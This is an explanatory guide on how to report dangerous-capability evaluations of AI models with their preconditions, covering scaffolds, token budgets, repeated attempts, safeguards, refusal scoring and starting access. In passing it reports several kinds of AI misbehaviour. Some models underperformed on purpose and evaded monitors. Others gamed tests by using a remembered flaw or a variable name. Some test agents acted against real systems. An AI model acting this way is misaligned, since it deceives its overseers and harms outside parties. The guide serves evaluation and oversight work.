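# Reporting Dangerous AI Capability Results with Their Preconditions and Chaining Requirements

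## What a dangerous-capability result says and what it depends on

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes run their own. The results affect which models are released to the public, what protections those models have, and what governments advise others to prepare for.

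Each result comes from one particular set-up. The testers chose a version of the model, gave it tools and a time limit, left its protections on or switched them off, and often gave it a proxy task, which is a safer or simpler substitute for the harmful one. A precondition is anything that had to be true or supplied for the reported result to occur. Preconditions can easily be lost between a technical paper and a headline, and without them the reported number may mean something quite different.

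CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, treats a capability as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm. A good explanation of uranium enrichment, for example, does not provide the centrifuges needed to do it. On this view, a reader can't judge the danger from a score without also knowing which actor the testers had in mind, what that actor already has, and which obstacle the model removes.

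### Who runs the tests and who reads them

Developers run safety tests on their own models and publish the results at release in a document called a system card. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies that twelve companies have published for managing catastrophic risks. These policies typically set capability thresholds. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has said it will add safeguards that match that level of capability or hold back release. Safeguards here are the refusal training, classifiers and account checks that limit harmful use of a deployed model.

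In August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical, its top cyber threshold. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), further benchmarks and expert-led tests had persuaded the company that the model met that threshold, and it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. Its change log lists later edits, including corrected scores on a health benchmark that OpenAI had misconfigured, so anyone citing a system card should give the date of the version.

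The UK set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to inform governments about AI risks, and AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, sometimes test models together, as they did for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model. Private firms such as the security company Irregular also test models. Outside testers usually work under tighter constraints than the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that they often have little time and limited access to the model and information, which can make a test less rigorous and reduce the confidence it deserves.

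Dangerous-capability results have a wider audience than their technical detail suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these evaluations. Regulators, investors, businesses that build on the models and civil society groups can also use them. Most of these people will never run a test themselves, and many will learn of the results second-hand.

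### The main kinds of test

A question set is a list of written questions, often on biology or chemistry, with answers that testers score against an answer key or grading guide. It measures knowledge and reasoning on paper. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must solve a self-contained security puzzle by retrieving a hidden string, so success is easy to check. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practice attacks and tests, in which the model must link many steps. One AISI range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

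In expert-led tests, specialists direct the model at a realistic target and adjust their approach as they learn what it can do. OpenAI's specialists tested Astra this way against a hardened browser and operating system. An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with the model than with other available resources, such as internet search. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, notes that uplift studies often use randomised controlled trials.

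Results depend heavily on the test format. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers one model on three suites. Astra solved 20 of 22 well-scoped single tasks at least once. Its average success rate was 59% on a suite of longer scenarios. On a suite built around real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard, and none in the highest tier. A claim that Astra solves nine in ten cyber challenges would reflect only the first suite and mislead readers about the other two. The first two figures also measure different things, since solving a task at least once is a more lenient standard than an average success rate.

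### The form of a complete claim

A capability result is a conditional probability. Written out, it has this form:

P(outcome | model version, scaffold, budget, safeguards, starting access, environment)

The bar means "given". The scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work over many steps. The budget is mostly a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, but the number of attempts also matters. Starting access is whatever the testers provided at the start, such as a foothold (access to one machine or account inside a network). The environment is the system under attack and any active defenders, people who watch a network and respond to attacks in progress.

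AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, comes close to filling every slot. It covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Here is its test of one of them, GLM-5.2, on The Last Ones:

| Part of the claim | What AISI reported |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Average number of steps completed, out of 32, over 10 runs |
| Model version | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 |
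| Scaffold and elicitation | No elicitation or optimisation specific to the model |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per run |
| Safeguards | Largely no obstacle to the tests |
| Starting access | Attack begins at the point of initial network access |
| Environment | About 20 machines on 4 subnets; no active defenders, defensive tooling or penalty for setting off alerts |

Most readers want an overall probability of harm, which no single test supplies. Calculating it would require multiplying the probability of harm under each combination of conditions by how often that combination arises in the world, then adding the products. A test gives one term of that sum, and reporting its result without the conditions treats that term as the total.

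Dropping the conditions from a result can mislead readers. In an invented example, an institute reports that the model Heron 2 took over a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. The model ran without safeguards on a budget of 100 million tokens, started with an employee's login, and faced no defenders. A newspaper shortens this to "Heron 2 can take over company networks 80% of the time." The head of IT at a hospital reads this and concludes that anyone with a subscription would probably get into the hospital's network.

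If an attacker who has got past the safeguards obtains a login in one try out of ten, and the hospital's staff miss a quarter of such intrusions, the chance of success per attempt falls to 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%. That is one fortieth of the headline figure, but a criminal group that tried a thousand hospitals once each could still expect about 20 successes.

### Conditions that pull in opposite directions

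Tests can err in both directions, so readers can't simply discount the results. One experiment in AISI's report on open-weight models has a source of error in each direction. The range had no defenders, which made it easier to attack than a well-protected company network. But AISI judged that its set-up probably understates the models' maximum capability slightly, because it made no special effort at elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. The same result can therefore overstate the danger to a guarded network and understate what a determined user could get from the model, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

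Familiarity with the test material can inflate a score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which testers supply a known software flaw and the model has to develop an attack from it. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, the possibility that test material was in the model's training data, and built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Safety restrictions on testing may lower a score. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had given agents internet access during cyber tests to mirror the tools an attacker would have, and that in a small number of runs agents used it to act against real systems. AISI has since tightened that access, which was clearly right, but a model tested with fewer tools than a real attacker has may score lower than it would if that attacker were using it.

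Whether a test condition overstates or understates the danger depends on which user the reader has in mind. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the institute's hardest cyber range in every completed run. That condition makes the test easier than real use for an ordinary customer of the public product, but it may be about right for someone who has stolen the model or found a reliable way round its safeguards. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the model, the test and the time, but not that the safeguards were off, which is in the article's summary one line below.

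### Why success shows more than failure

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do so under the test conditions. If a model fails, either it lacks the capability or the testers did not elicit it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it during a test).

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue from this that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type on a 2024 benchmark. Google researchers then put the same model in a better scaffold, Project Naptime, without retraining it, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes the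 lower-bound point as commonplace in the field.

When a model fails a capability test, how reassuring that is depends on how good the test was. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to have a capability or lack it, and let q be the chance that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. After a failure, the probability that the model has the capability anyway is (1 − q)/(2 − q). This is about 5% for a thorough test with q at 95%, and about 29% for a middling one with q at 60%. But q is hard to know because, as Barnett and Thiergart observe, no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a capability as well as possible. Models may also deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that Astra could do so without detection in adversarial tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

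Failures still provide some evidence, though. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out added misuse risk from an existing model if they were better than any likely attacker at drawing out its abilities, for instance because they had a version without safety training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also mentions testing such "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse requests, as a way to reduce underestimation. Repeated failures are stronger evidence, but even ten failures in ten independent attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 26% per attempt.

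Successes also need checking, since a model may have seen the answers before or found a shortcut. Even a genuine success is evidence mainly about the conditions it was achieved under. A 60% score on a standard set of security questions predicts a score of about 60% on similar questions, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model could break into a bank's network.

### Overreaction and underreaction

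Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want test reports to help outsiders avoid excessive or insufficient caution. Whether caution is excessive or insufficient depends on the decision being made. Overreaction means taking a more costly or restrictive step than the result, read with its conditions, supports for that decision, and underreaction means taking a weaker step than it supports. Both should be judged by the evidence available at the time, so a precaution against an attack that never came may still have been right.

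In the hospital example, suppose a successful attack would cost £20 million and the hospital expects one serious attempt this year. Cutting off all remote access would prevent the attack but cost £1 million, so it is worthwhile only if the attempt has more than a 5% chance of success. Stronger login checks would prevent this particular attack equally well for £100,000, so they are worthwhile above 0.5%. The real chance is 2%. A head of IT who believes the 80% headline and cuts off remote access has therefore overreacted. Skipping the login checks would be an underreaction, which could happen if the head of IT notices that the test was run with safeguards off and decides it has no bearing on hospitals. If the login checks are the only proposal, believing the headline does no harm, because 80% and 2% are both above 0.5%.

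The same holds for real results. After AISI published its Zero Energy findings, which came from tests with the safeguards off, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that AI progress changes the risk calculus for all organisations. A test without safeguards leaves out most of what matters to someone deciding whether the public version of Astra is safe to sell. But it is relevant to an organisation deciding whether to strengthen its network, because attackers may later have comparable models with no effective safeguards. In July AISI put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, but cautioned that this did not predict how soon they would match the most recent jumps in capability.

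## How the model was set up: scaffold, budget, attempts and safeguards

Testers choose the scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and safeguards before a run begins. An attacker makes the same choices with different money, skill and access, so a model may do better or worse for the attacker than it did in the test.

### Scaffold and tools

A language model by itself only produces text. The scaffold turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and feeds the results back to the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the scaffold also selects which earlier text to keep. For the tests in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI added a compaction tool, which let models keep track of more of their earlier work in the same space.

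OpenAI describes its capability results for Astra as a lower bound. It tried various scaffolds and prompts, but notes that other scaffolds, further training or longer runs could bring out behaviour it did not see in testing.

A score is a lower bound on capability only if the successes behind it are genuine. OpenAI reports, for example, that in one task on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100%, Astra failed to build a working attack from the flaw the testers supplied, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. In a test on protein binding, some interim model versions used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many of the candidate answers were right. OpenAI has since retired that test.

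Testers would need to run the same model in two scaffolds, with nothing else changed, to measure what a scaffold adds. Project Naptime came close to this with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, but newer models may gain more or less from a better scaffold. AISI could not say precisely how much of the performance in its own tests came from the scaffold rather than the models. But when it ran older and newer models in the same type of scaffold, the newer ones made better use of long runs, which suggests that this ability depends on the model.

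Two tests of Astra show how hard it is to isolate the scaffold's effect. Irregular ran the model in sandboxes without public internet access and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that each take on part of the work), and it developed working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The extra tools and agents may explain some of the difference, but the targets also differed, and the two organisations may define "hardened" differently.

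Some benchmarks deliberately limit the model's tools. For ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known software flaws, OpenAI used a version that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing extra software. These restrictions make it harder for the model to cheat or break out of the test environment, but the scores may somewhat understate what someone misusing the model could do.

Testers may also have a better scaffold than most attackers. Their result would then overstate what those attackers could do at first, but a scaffold is software, so others can copy a good one once someone publishes it. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding can force a company to update its protections even if the model's capabilities stay the same. A report should therefore date its result. It should also name the scaffold, list the tools, give any setting that controls how long the model reasons,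 and say whether the model had internet access and how many agents worked at once.

Readers also need to know whether the testers tuned the scaffold to the model. Running every model in one untuned scaffold makes sense for comparing models, although the scaffold may suit some better than others. Tuning makes more sense for judging how dangerous a particular model could become.

### Token budget

Until late 2025 the token budget mattered less than it does now. According to AISI, many models got stuck early in a long task, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular then tested models released before and during November 2025 with much larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of acting and seeing the result. The recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. For about 8% of AISI's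 tasks, they succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so that every doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

Here S is the success rate, B is the budget, B₀ is a smaller reference budget, and g is the gain in S per doubling of the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so g is about 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, 100 million tokens would give about 35%, and the next 5 points would take another 100 million. The trend has to flatten eventually because no success rate can exceed 100%. But *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released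 between August 2024 and February 2026, found the same logarithmic pattern on two cyber ranges and no plateau at the budgets tested.

Task length helps explain the pattern. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents need thousands of tokens for work that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Raising the budget lets agents finish longer tasks, and a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones range on fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, it would have recorded only failures and could have concluded that none of the models were able to finish the range.

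The token budget also affects estimates of how quickly AI is improving. AISI measures an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the horizon's upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which makes its doubling time about three-eighths shorter. Two forecasters looking at the same models could therefore disagree substantially about next year because they used different budgets.

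The turn limit can also affect comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. On ExploitBench, Sol did better at the standard limit of 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600.

More tokens don't improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Laboratory work gives slower and noisier feedback, so the cyber results may not carry over to biology.

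Attackers can usually afford a large token budget. A run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A test with a much lower cap will therefore tend to understate what even a poorly funded attacker could do.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, attempts that cost $2 each and succeed 4% of the time have a cost per success of $50. This falls to $25 for $10 attempts that succeed 40% of the time, then rises to $80 for $40 attempts that succeed 50% of the time. AISI and Irregular saw the same pattern on their difficult tasks. Beyond some point, extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already gone wrong.

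The most informative way to report all this is a curve of success against budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is a lower bound. If it is flat, more tokens probably wouldn't help in that scaffold. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, on an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, gives such a curve for The Last Ones and notes that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. It also gives the number of runs behind each part of the curve. Some older models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that, so their curves are less reliable past that point. A report with no room for a curve should at least give the limit and say how many failed runs reached it.

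### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all k of them is (1 − p)^k. So:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts, because 1 − 0.7⁵ is about 0.83. A report that gives one of these percentages without saying whether it applies to one attempt or five could mislead readers by a factor of nearly three.

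The formula gives too high an answer when attempts on the same target tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time against half of all targets and never against the other half. Its average success rate is still 30%, but five attempts against a randomly chosen target succeed at least once only about 49% of the time, because extra attempts don't help against the second half. To estimate what repeated attempts would achieve, a reader needs the results for each task as well as the average.

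Published scores use both measures. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench counts anything the model achieved in five attempts at each flaw. On Irregular's suite of longer scenarios, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 9 of 10 at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of 10. Their average success rates were 59% and 27%. Astra's score is therefore one and a half times Sol's when counting scenarios solved at least once, and more than twice Sol's when using the average success rate.

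Testers with a fixed token budget have to choose between a few long attempts and many short ones, such as one attempt at 100 million tokens or ten at 10 million each. The ten shorter attempts may be better on short tasks where success depends heavily on luck. On The Last Ones, they would not have helped any model that AISI had tested.

The right number of attempts to assume depends on what the attacker loses by failing. Someone looking for a flaw in software can practise on their own copy without anyone else knowing how often they fail. They can keep trying until their money runs out, so the chance of at least one success is the more relevant figure. On a live network, a failed attempt may alert defenders, who can then remove the attacker's access. A failed laboratory experiment may use up scarce materials and weeks of work.

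To include this risk in the calculation, let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack. The attacker gets another try only after failing without being stopped, which happens with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d). The chance of success within k attempts is then p(1 − r^k)/(1 − r). With p at 30% and up to five attempts, the attacker succeeds 83% of the time if failures never end the attack, 46% if they end it half the time, and 30% if they always end it.

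The same arithmetic applies to attempts to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI tests Astra against repeated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. If a safeguard stopped 99% of independent attempts, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one of 100 got through. Suspending accounts helps by reducing the number of attempts an attacker gets.

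### What a handful of runs can show

Long cyber tests take a lot of time and computation, so testers often run them only about ten times. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. The best single estimate of its success rate is 30%, but with so few runs, the true rate could easily be much higher or lower.

A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a version that works fairly well for small numbers of runs. For a share p̂ of successes in n runs, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

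[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Successes | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% | about 6% to 51% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | about 11% to 60% |
| 11 of 11 | 100% | about 74% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | about 76% to 100% |

The first two rows are real results for different models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 2 of 10 runs and concludes that it is nearly as good as Mythos Preview. That may be right, but these runs are also compatible with GPT-5.5 being better. If two models both had a true success rate of 25% and each made ten runs, their numbers of successes would differ about four times in five.

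The uncertainty also affects any calculation about repeated attempts. If the true rate for Mythos Preview is between 11% and 60%, its chance of at least one success in five attempts is between about 43% and 99%. The 83% above applies only if the rate is exactly 30%.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all twelve of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). That is much stronger evidence, but it still allows for a model that fails nearly a quarter of the time. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. According to AISI's summary, both models solved the range in every completed run. This excludes the interrupted run, which is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model. Counting that run as a failure would give 11 of 12 and an interval of about 65% to 99%. Because the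 choice makes some difference, a report should say how many runs the testers started, how many they excluded and why.

These intervals cover only random variation between runs of the same test, so they don't account for differences between that test and another network.

### Safeguards and model versions

One model can be available in several versions with different safeguards. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gives approved security workers wider access, had two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue provided GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer layer of safeguards that screens requests about cybersecurity. Daybreak Red provided GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained further so that it would refuse fewer requests and do better at some security tasks. OpenAI measured how often each version completed requests for advanced cyber work, such as developing a chain of exploits:

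| Version | Who could use it | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full safeguards | General users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | Users approved for advanced work | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol still refused nearly all of them by itself. A report that uses the phrase "safeguards off" should therefore specify whether the testers switched off the classifiers, used a model trained not to refuse, or did both.

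A completion rate also shows only how often the model went along with a request, and some of the work it produced may have been poor. GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the worse result to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training in security work, any difference between it and Sol combines the effects of that training and of fewer refusals.

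The 1.5% figure also doesn't mean that the public version would stop 98.5% of attackers, because a determined attacker can reword a request or divide the work into parts that look harmless. OpenAI's account of the threats to Astra includes users who combine individually permitted steps across sessions and accounts, and attackers who take over a trusted user's account. An attacker who took over such an account would have the trusted version's capabilities, so test results for these versions matter to more people than the approved users. The same applies to the cybersecurity model described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI introduced that model in November 2026 and trained it to find and validate exploitable flaws within the scope that researchers set.

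Helpful-only models come closest to showing what a model could do if it never refused, but they don't always score higher. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a human protein, OpenAI reports 0.40 for Astra and 0.35 for a helpful-only model. On a test of predicting interactions between viruses and host proteins, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45. Both models were well below OpenAI's provisional thresholds, which were 0.60 for the first test and 0.75 for the second. The training that removes refusals may have made the helpful-only model less skilled, or the differences may be due to chance. OpenAI used the higher score for the human protein test, which makes sense if the aim is to measure the most the model can do.

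### Scoring refusals

If testers use a version that sometimes refuses, they have to decide how to score the refusals, and that choice can change the score substantially. OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up by doing the work, has 60 multiple-choice questions about biological threats. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and partial answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%, or 54 out of 60. These figures imply that Astra refused or only partly answered 16 questions and got 6 wrong.

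SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks and also tested Astra, scores refusals in another way. It leaves out the questions that a model refuses and reports the percentage correct among the rest. Applied to OpenAI's test, this gives a third score:

| Treatment of the 16 refusals and partial answers | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 / 60 | 63.3% |
| Leave them out | 38 / 44 | 86.4% |
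| Count them as right | 54 / 60 | 90.0% |

OpenAI's threshold for this test is 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is counted. Astra is below it on the first method and above it on the other two. To reach 80%, it would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 questions it refused correctly. Random guessing among four options would be expected to get 4 right, for a total of 70%. So Astra would have had to know a good deal about the refused questions, which seems likely given that it got 38 of the other 44 right. But it may have refused the hardest questions, in which case its score on the others is a poor guide.

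The 90% is an upper bound because it assumes Astra would have answered all 16 correctly. The bound applies only to the test as OpenAI ran it, since with better elicitation Astra might also have correctly answered some of the 6 questions it got wrong.

With this adjustment, a model can raise its score by refusing more questions, and a model that refused all 60 would score 100%. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in its reported scores to safety training rather than greater capability. A reader who saw only the adjusted scores might mistake what was mainly increased caution for a large increase in dangerous capability.

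On OpenAI's three other tests for the same capability threshold, the adjustment added between 4 and 15 percentage points to Astra's score but never moved it across the line. The scoring method matters most when the raw and adjusted scores fall on opposite sides of the line, as they did for tacit knowledge. The best remedy is to ask a helpful-only model the same questions, which replaces the assumption about refused questions with actual answers. If that isn't possible, a report should give the raw score, the number of refusals and the adjusted score.

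A low score can also come from a model that answers but performs below its ability. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that Astra underperformed on some of OpenAI's safety research tasks. A report that gives a low score should therefore state whether the testers checked for underperformance.

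## What the model was given at the start: access, credentials and information

A real attacker begins with a target and whatever is public about it. Testers usually start the model further along, either to save time or to study one skill by itself. Any access, credentials or information they give the model replaces work that an attacker might have to do.

### What testers hand over

| What the testers supply | What the model no longer has to do |
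|---|---|
| Network access | Get past an organisation's outer defences, for instance by deceiving an employee |
| An ordinary user account | Get onto the machine at all; it only has to gain more rights there |
| Passwords or other credentials | Steal, guess or buy a login |
| Source code | Work out from the finished program how the software behaves |
| The location of a flaw | Search the rest of the code |
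| A description of a flaw | Work out what the mistake is |
| A patch (the change that fixes a flaw) | Most of the search, since the patch shows which lines were wrong |
| An input that triggers a flaw | Show that the flaw is real and that an attacker can reach it |
| Hints | Choose between approaches and recognise dead ends |

Tests that sound alike can give the model quite different information at the start. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) provides the patch but no input that triggers the flaw. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides a triggering input and a description but, by default, no patch. OpenAI ran another benchmark, CVE-Bench, without giving the model a description or the source code, according to the appendix of Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

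Claude Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 of 41 flaws in ExploitBench (44%) and 157 of 898 in ExploitGym (17%). The starting materials may explain part of the gap, but several other differences may too. ExploitBench counted the best of three attempts and kept the software's standard protections on, while ExploitGym allowed one attempt and turned those protections off. Some ExploitGym flaws may also be impossible to exploit fully, as its developers told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70% allow full success.

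### ExploitBench and Astra's 100% score

All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other browsers. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, the patch, a short description, working copies of the vulnerable and fixed versions, and standard debugging tools. It can also submit its work for grading any number of times. It doesn't receive a working exploit (an attack that uses the flaw), although Lee and Brumley note that many of the patches come with a test that triggers some faulty behaviour.

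The benchmark has 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty lines to running code of the attacker's choice, which is a full exploit. The early milestones are easy for a model that has the patch, and all nine models that Lee and Brumley tested reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. A partial score can therefore look more alarming than it is. In the joint assessment that NIST published, Kimi K3 scored 32% without fully exploiting any flaw.

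For Astra, OpenAI ran five attempts at each flaw. The model got full credit for a flaw if any attempt produced a full exploit. Otherwise, it got partial credit equal to the share of the 16 milestones it reached across the five attempts. The final score is the average over all 41 flaws. A model that fully exploited 20 flaws and reached 8 milestones on each of the other 21 would score 74%.

Astra's 100% means that it produced at least one full exploit for every flaw, not that every attempt succeeded. As few as 41 successes in 205 attempts could have been enough, but so few would be very unlikely to include exactly one for each flaw. If the flaws were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model would need to succeed on about 56% of attempts to have a 50% chance of a perfect score. Astra also reached 100% at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tested, so its success rate was probably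 high.

The test still leaves out much of a real browser attack. OpenAI notes that the set-up keeps V8's ordinary protections where the version supports them but isn't a full Chrome browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues compare the top milestone to taking control of one browser tab (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026). To reach the rest of the computer, an attacker would usually have to escape a further sandbox, which limits what the tab can do. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work of turning an exploit into a usable weapon, such as hiding it from security software and making it reliable on machines that differ from the test copy. They warn against treating the scores as success rates for real attacks.

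### Contamination and the newer flaws

Because the flaws in ExploitBench are public, contamination is a risk for any model. Lee and Brumley guard against copied answers by running each submission several times with the memory arranged differently. In the main test runs, 429 submissions relied on fixed memory addresses, and none earned credit. This check doesn't stop a model from using a technique it remembers, and Lee and Brumley saw models do this much as a human researcher would.

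It also did not prevent the case in which Astra gave up on the supplied flaw and used another that it remembered. ExploitBench's final check establishes only that the attacker's code ran, not which flaw allowed it to run. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in ExploitGym by having a separate AI agent judge whether the model used the intended flaw.

How much contamination matters depends on the claim. An attack recalled from training data is a danger to anyone still running the old software, but it is weak evidence that the model could exploit a new flaw. OpenAI's newer set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws is a better test of that ability because the flaws were disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI reports that Astra produced full exploits at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Astra had Daybreak Blue access, so the result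 doesn't describe the default public version.

Memory of those particular flaws can't explain this result. Starting with known flaws is still much easier than starting with none, but Astra also found two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) during the test and used them in its attacks. It therefore did some of the searching that the benchmark was designed to make unnecessary.

### Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system

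In its expert-led tests, OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools, but no flaw to start from. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra therefore lacked help that security researchers normally give when they work with AI, such as pointing the model to a promising part of the code or stopping it from pursuing dead ends.

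In the browser test, Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. The absence of those protections was therefore a precondition of the first result only. Astra already had an attack to adapt, so the 12 hours don't measure how long it would have taken to develop one for the stable release from scratch.

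The finished attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Its only remaining precondition was that the browser open an HTML file, so an attacker would have to get someone to open it, for example by sending a link.

The operating-system attack took up to 12 hours and had a more demanding precondition, because it had to start from an ordinary user account. It ended with full control of the machine. An employee could use it, as could an intruder who had already taken over an employee's account, but someone with no access couldn't use it to break in from the internet.

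OpenAI's announcement describes Astra as combining several flaws in this attack, while OpenAI's system card describes it as finding several and using one to complete the attack. The difference matters to defenders because, if the attack needed several flaws, fixing any one of them would stop it. OpenAI has also withheld the product names to protect unpatched systems, so readers can't tell how easily an attacker could get the source code, which is public for Linux but not for Windows.

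### What changes when testers withhold information

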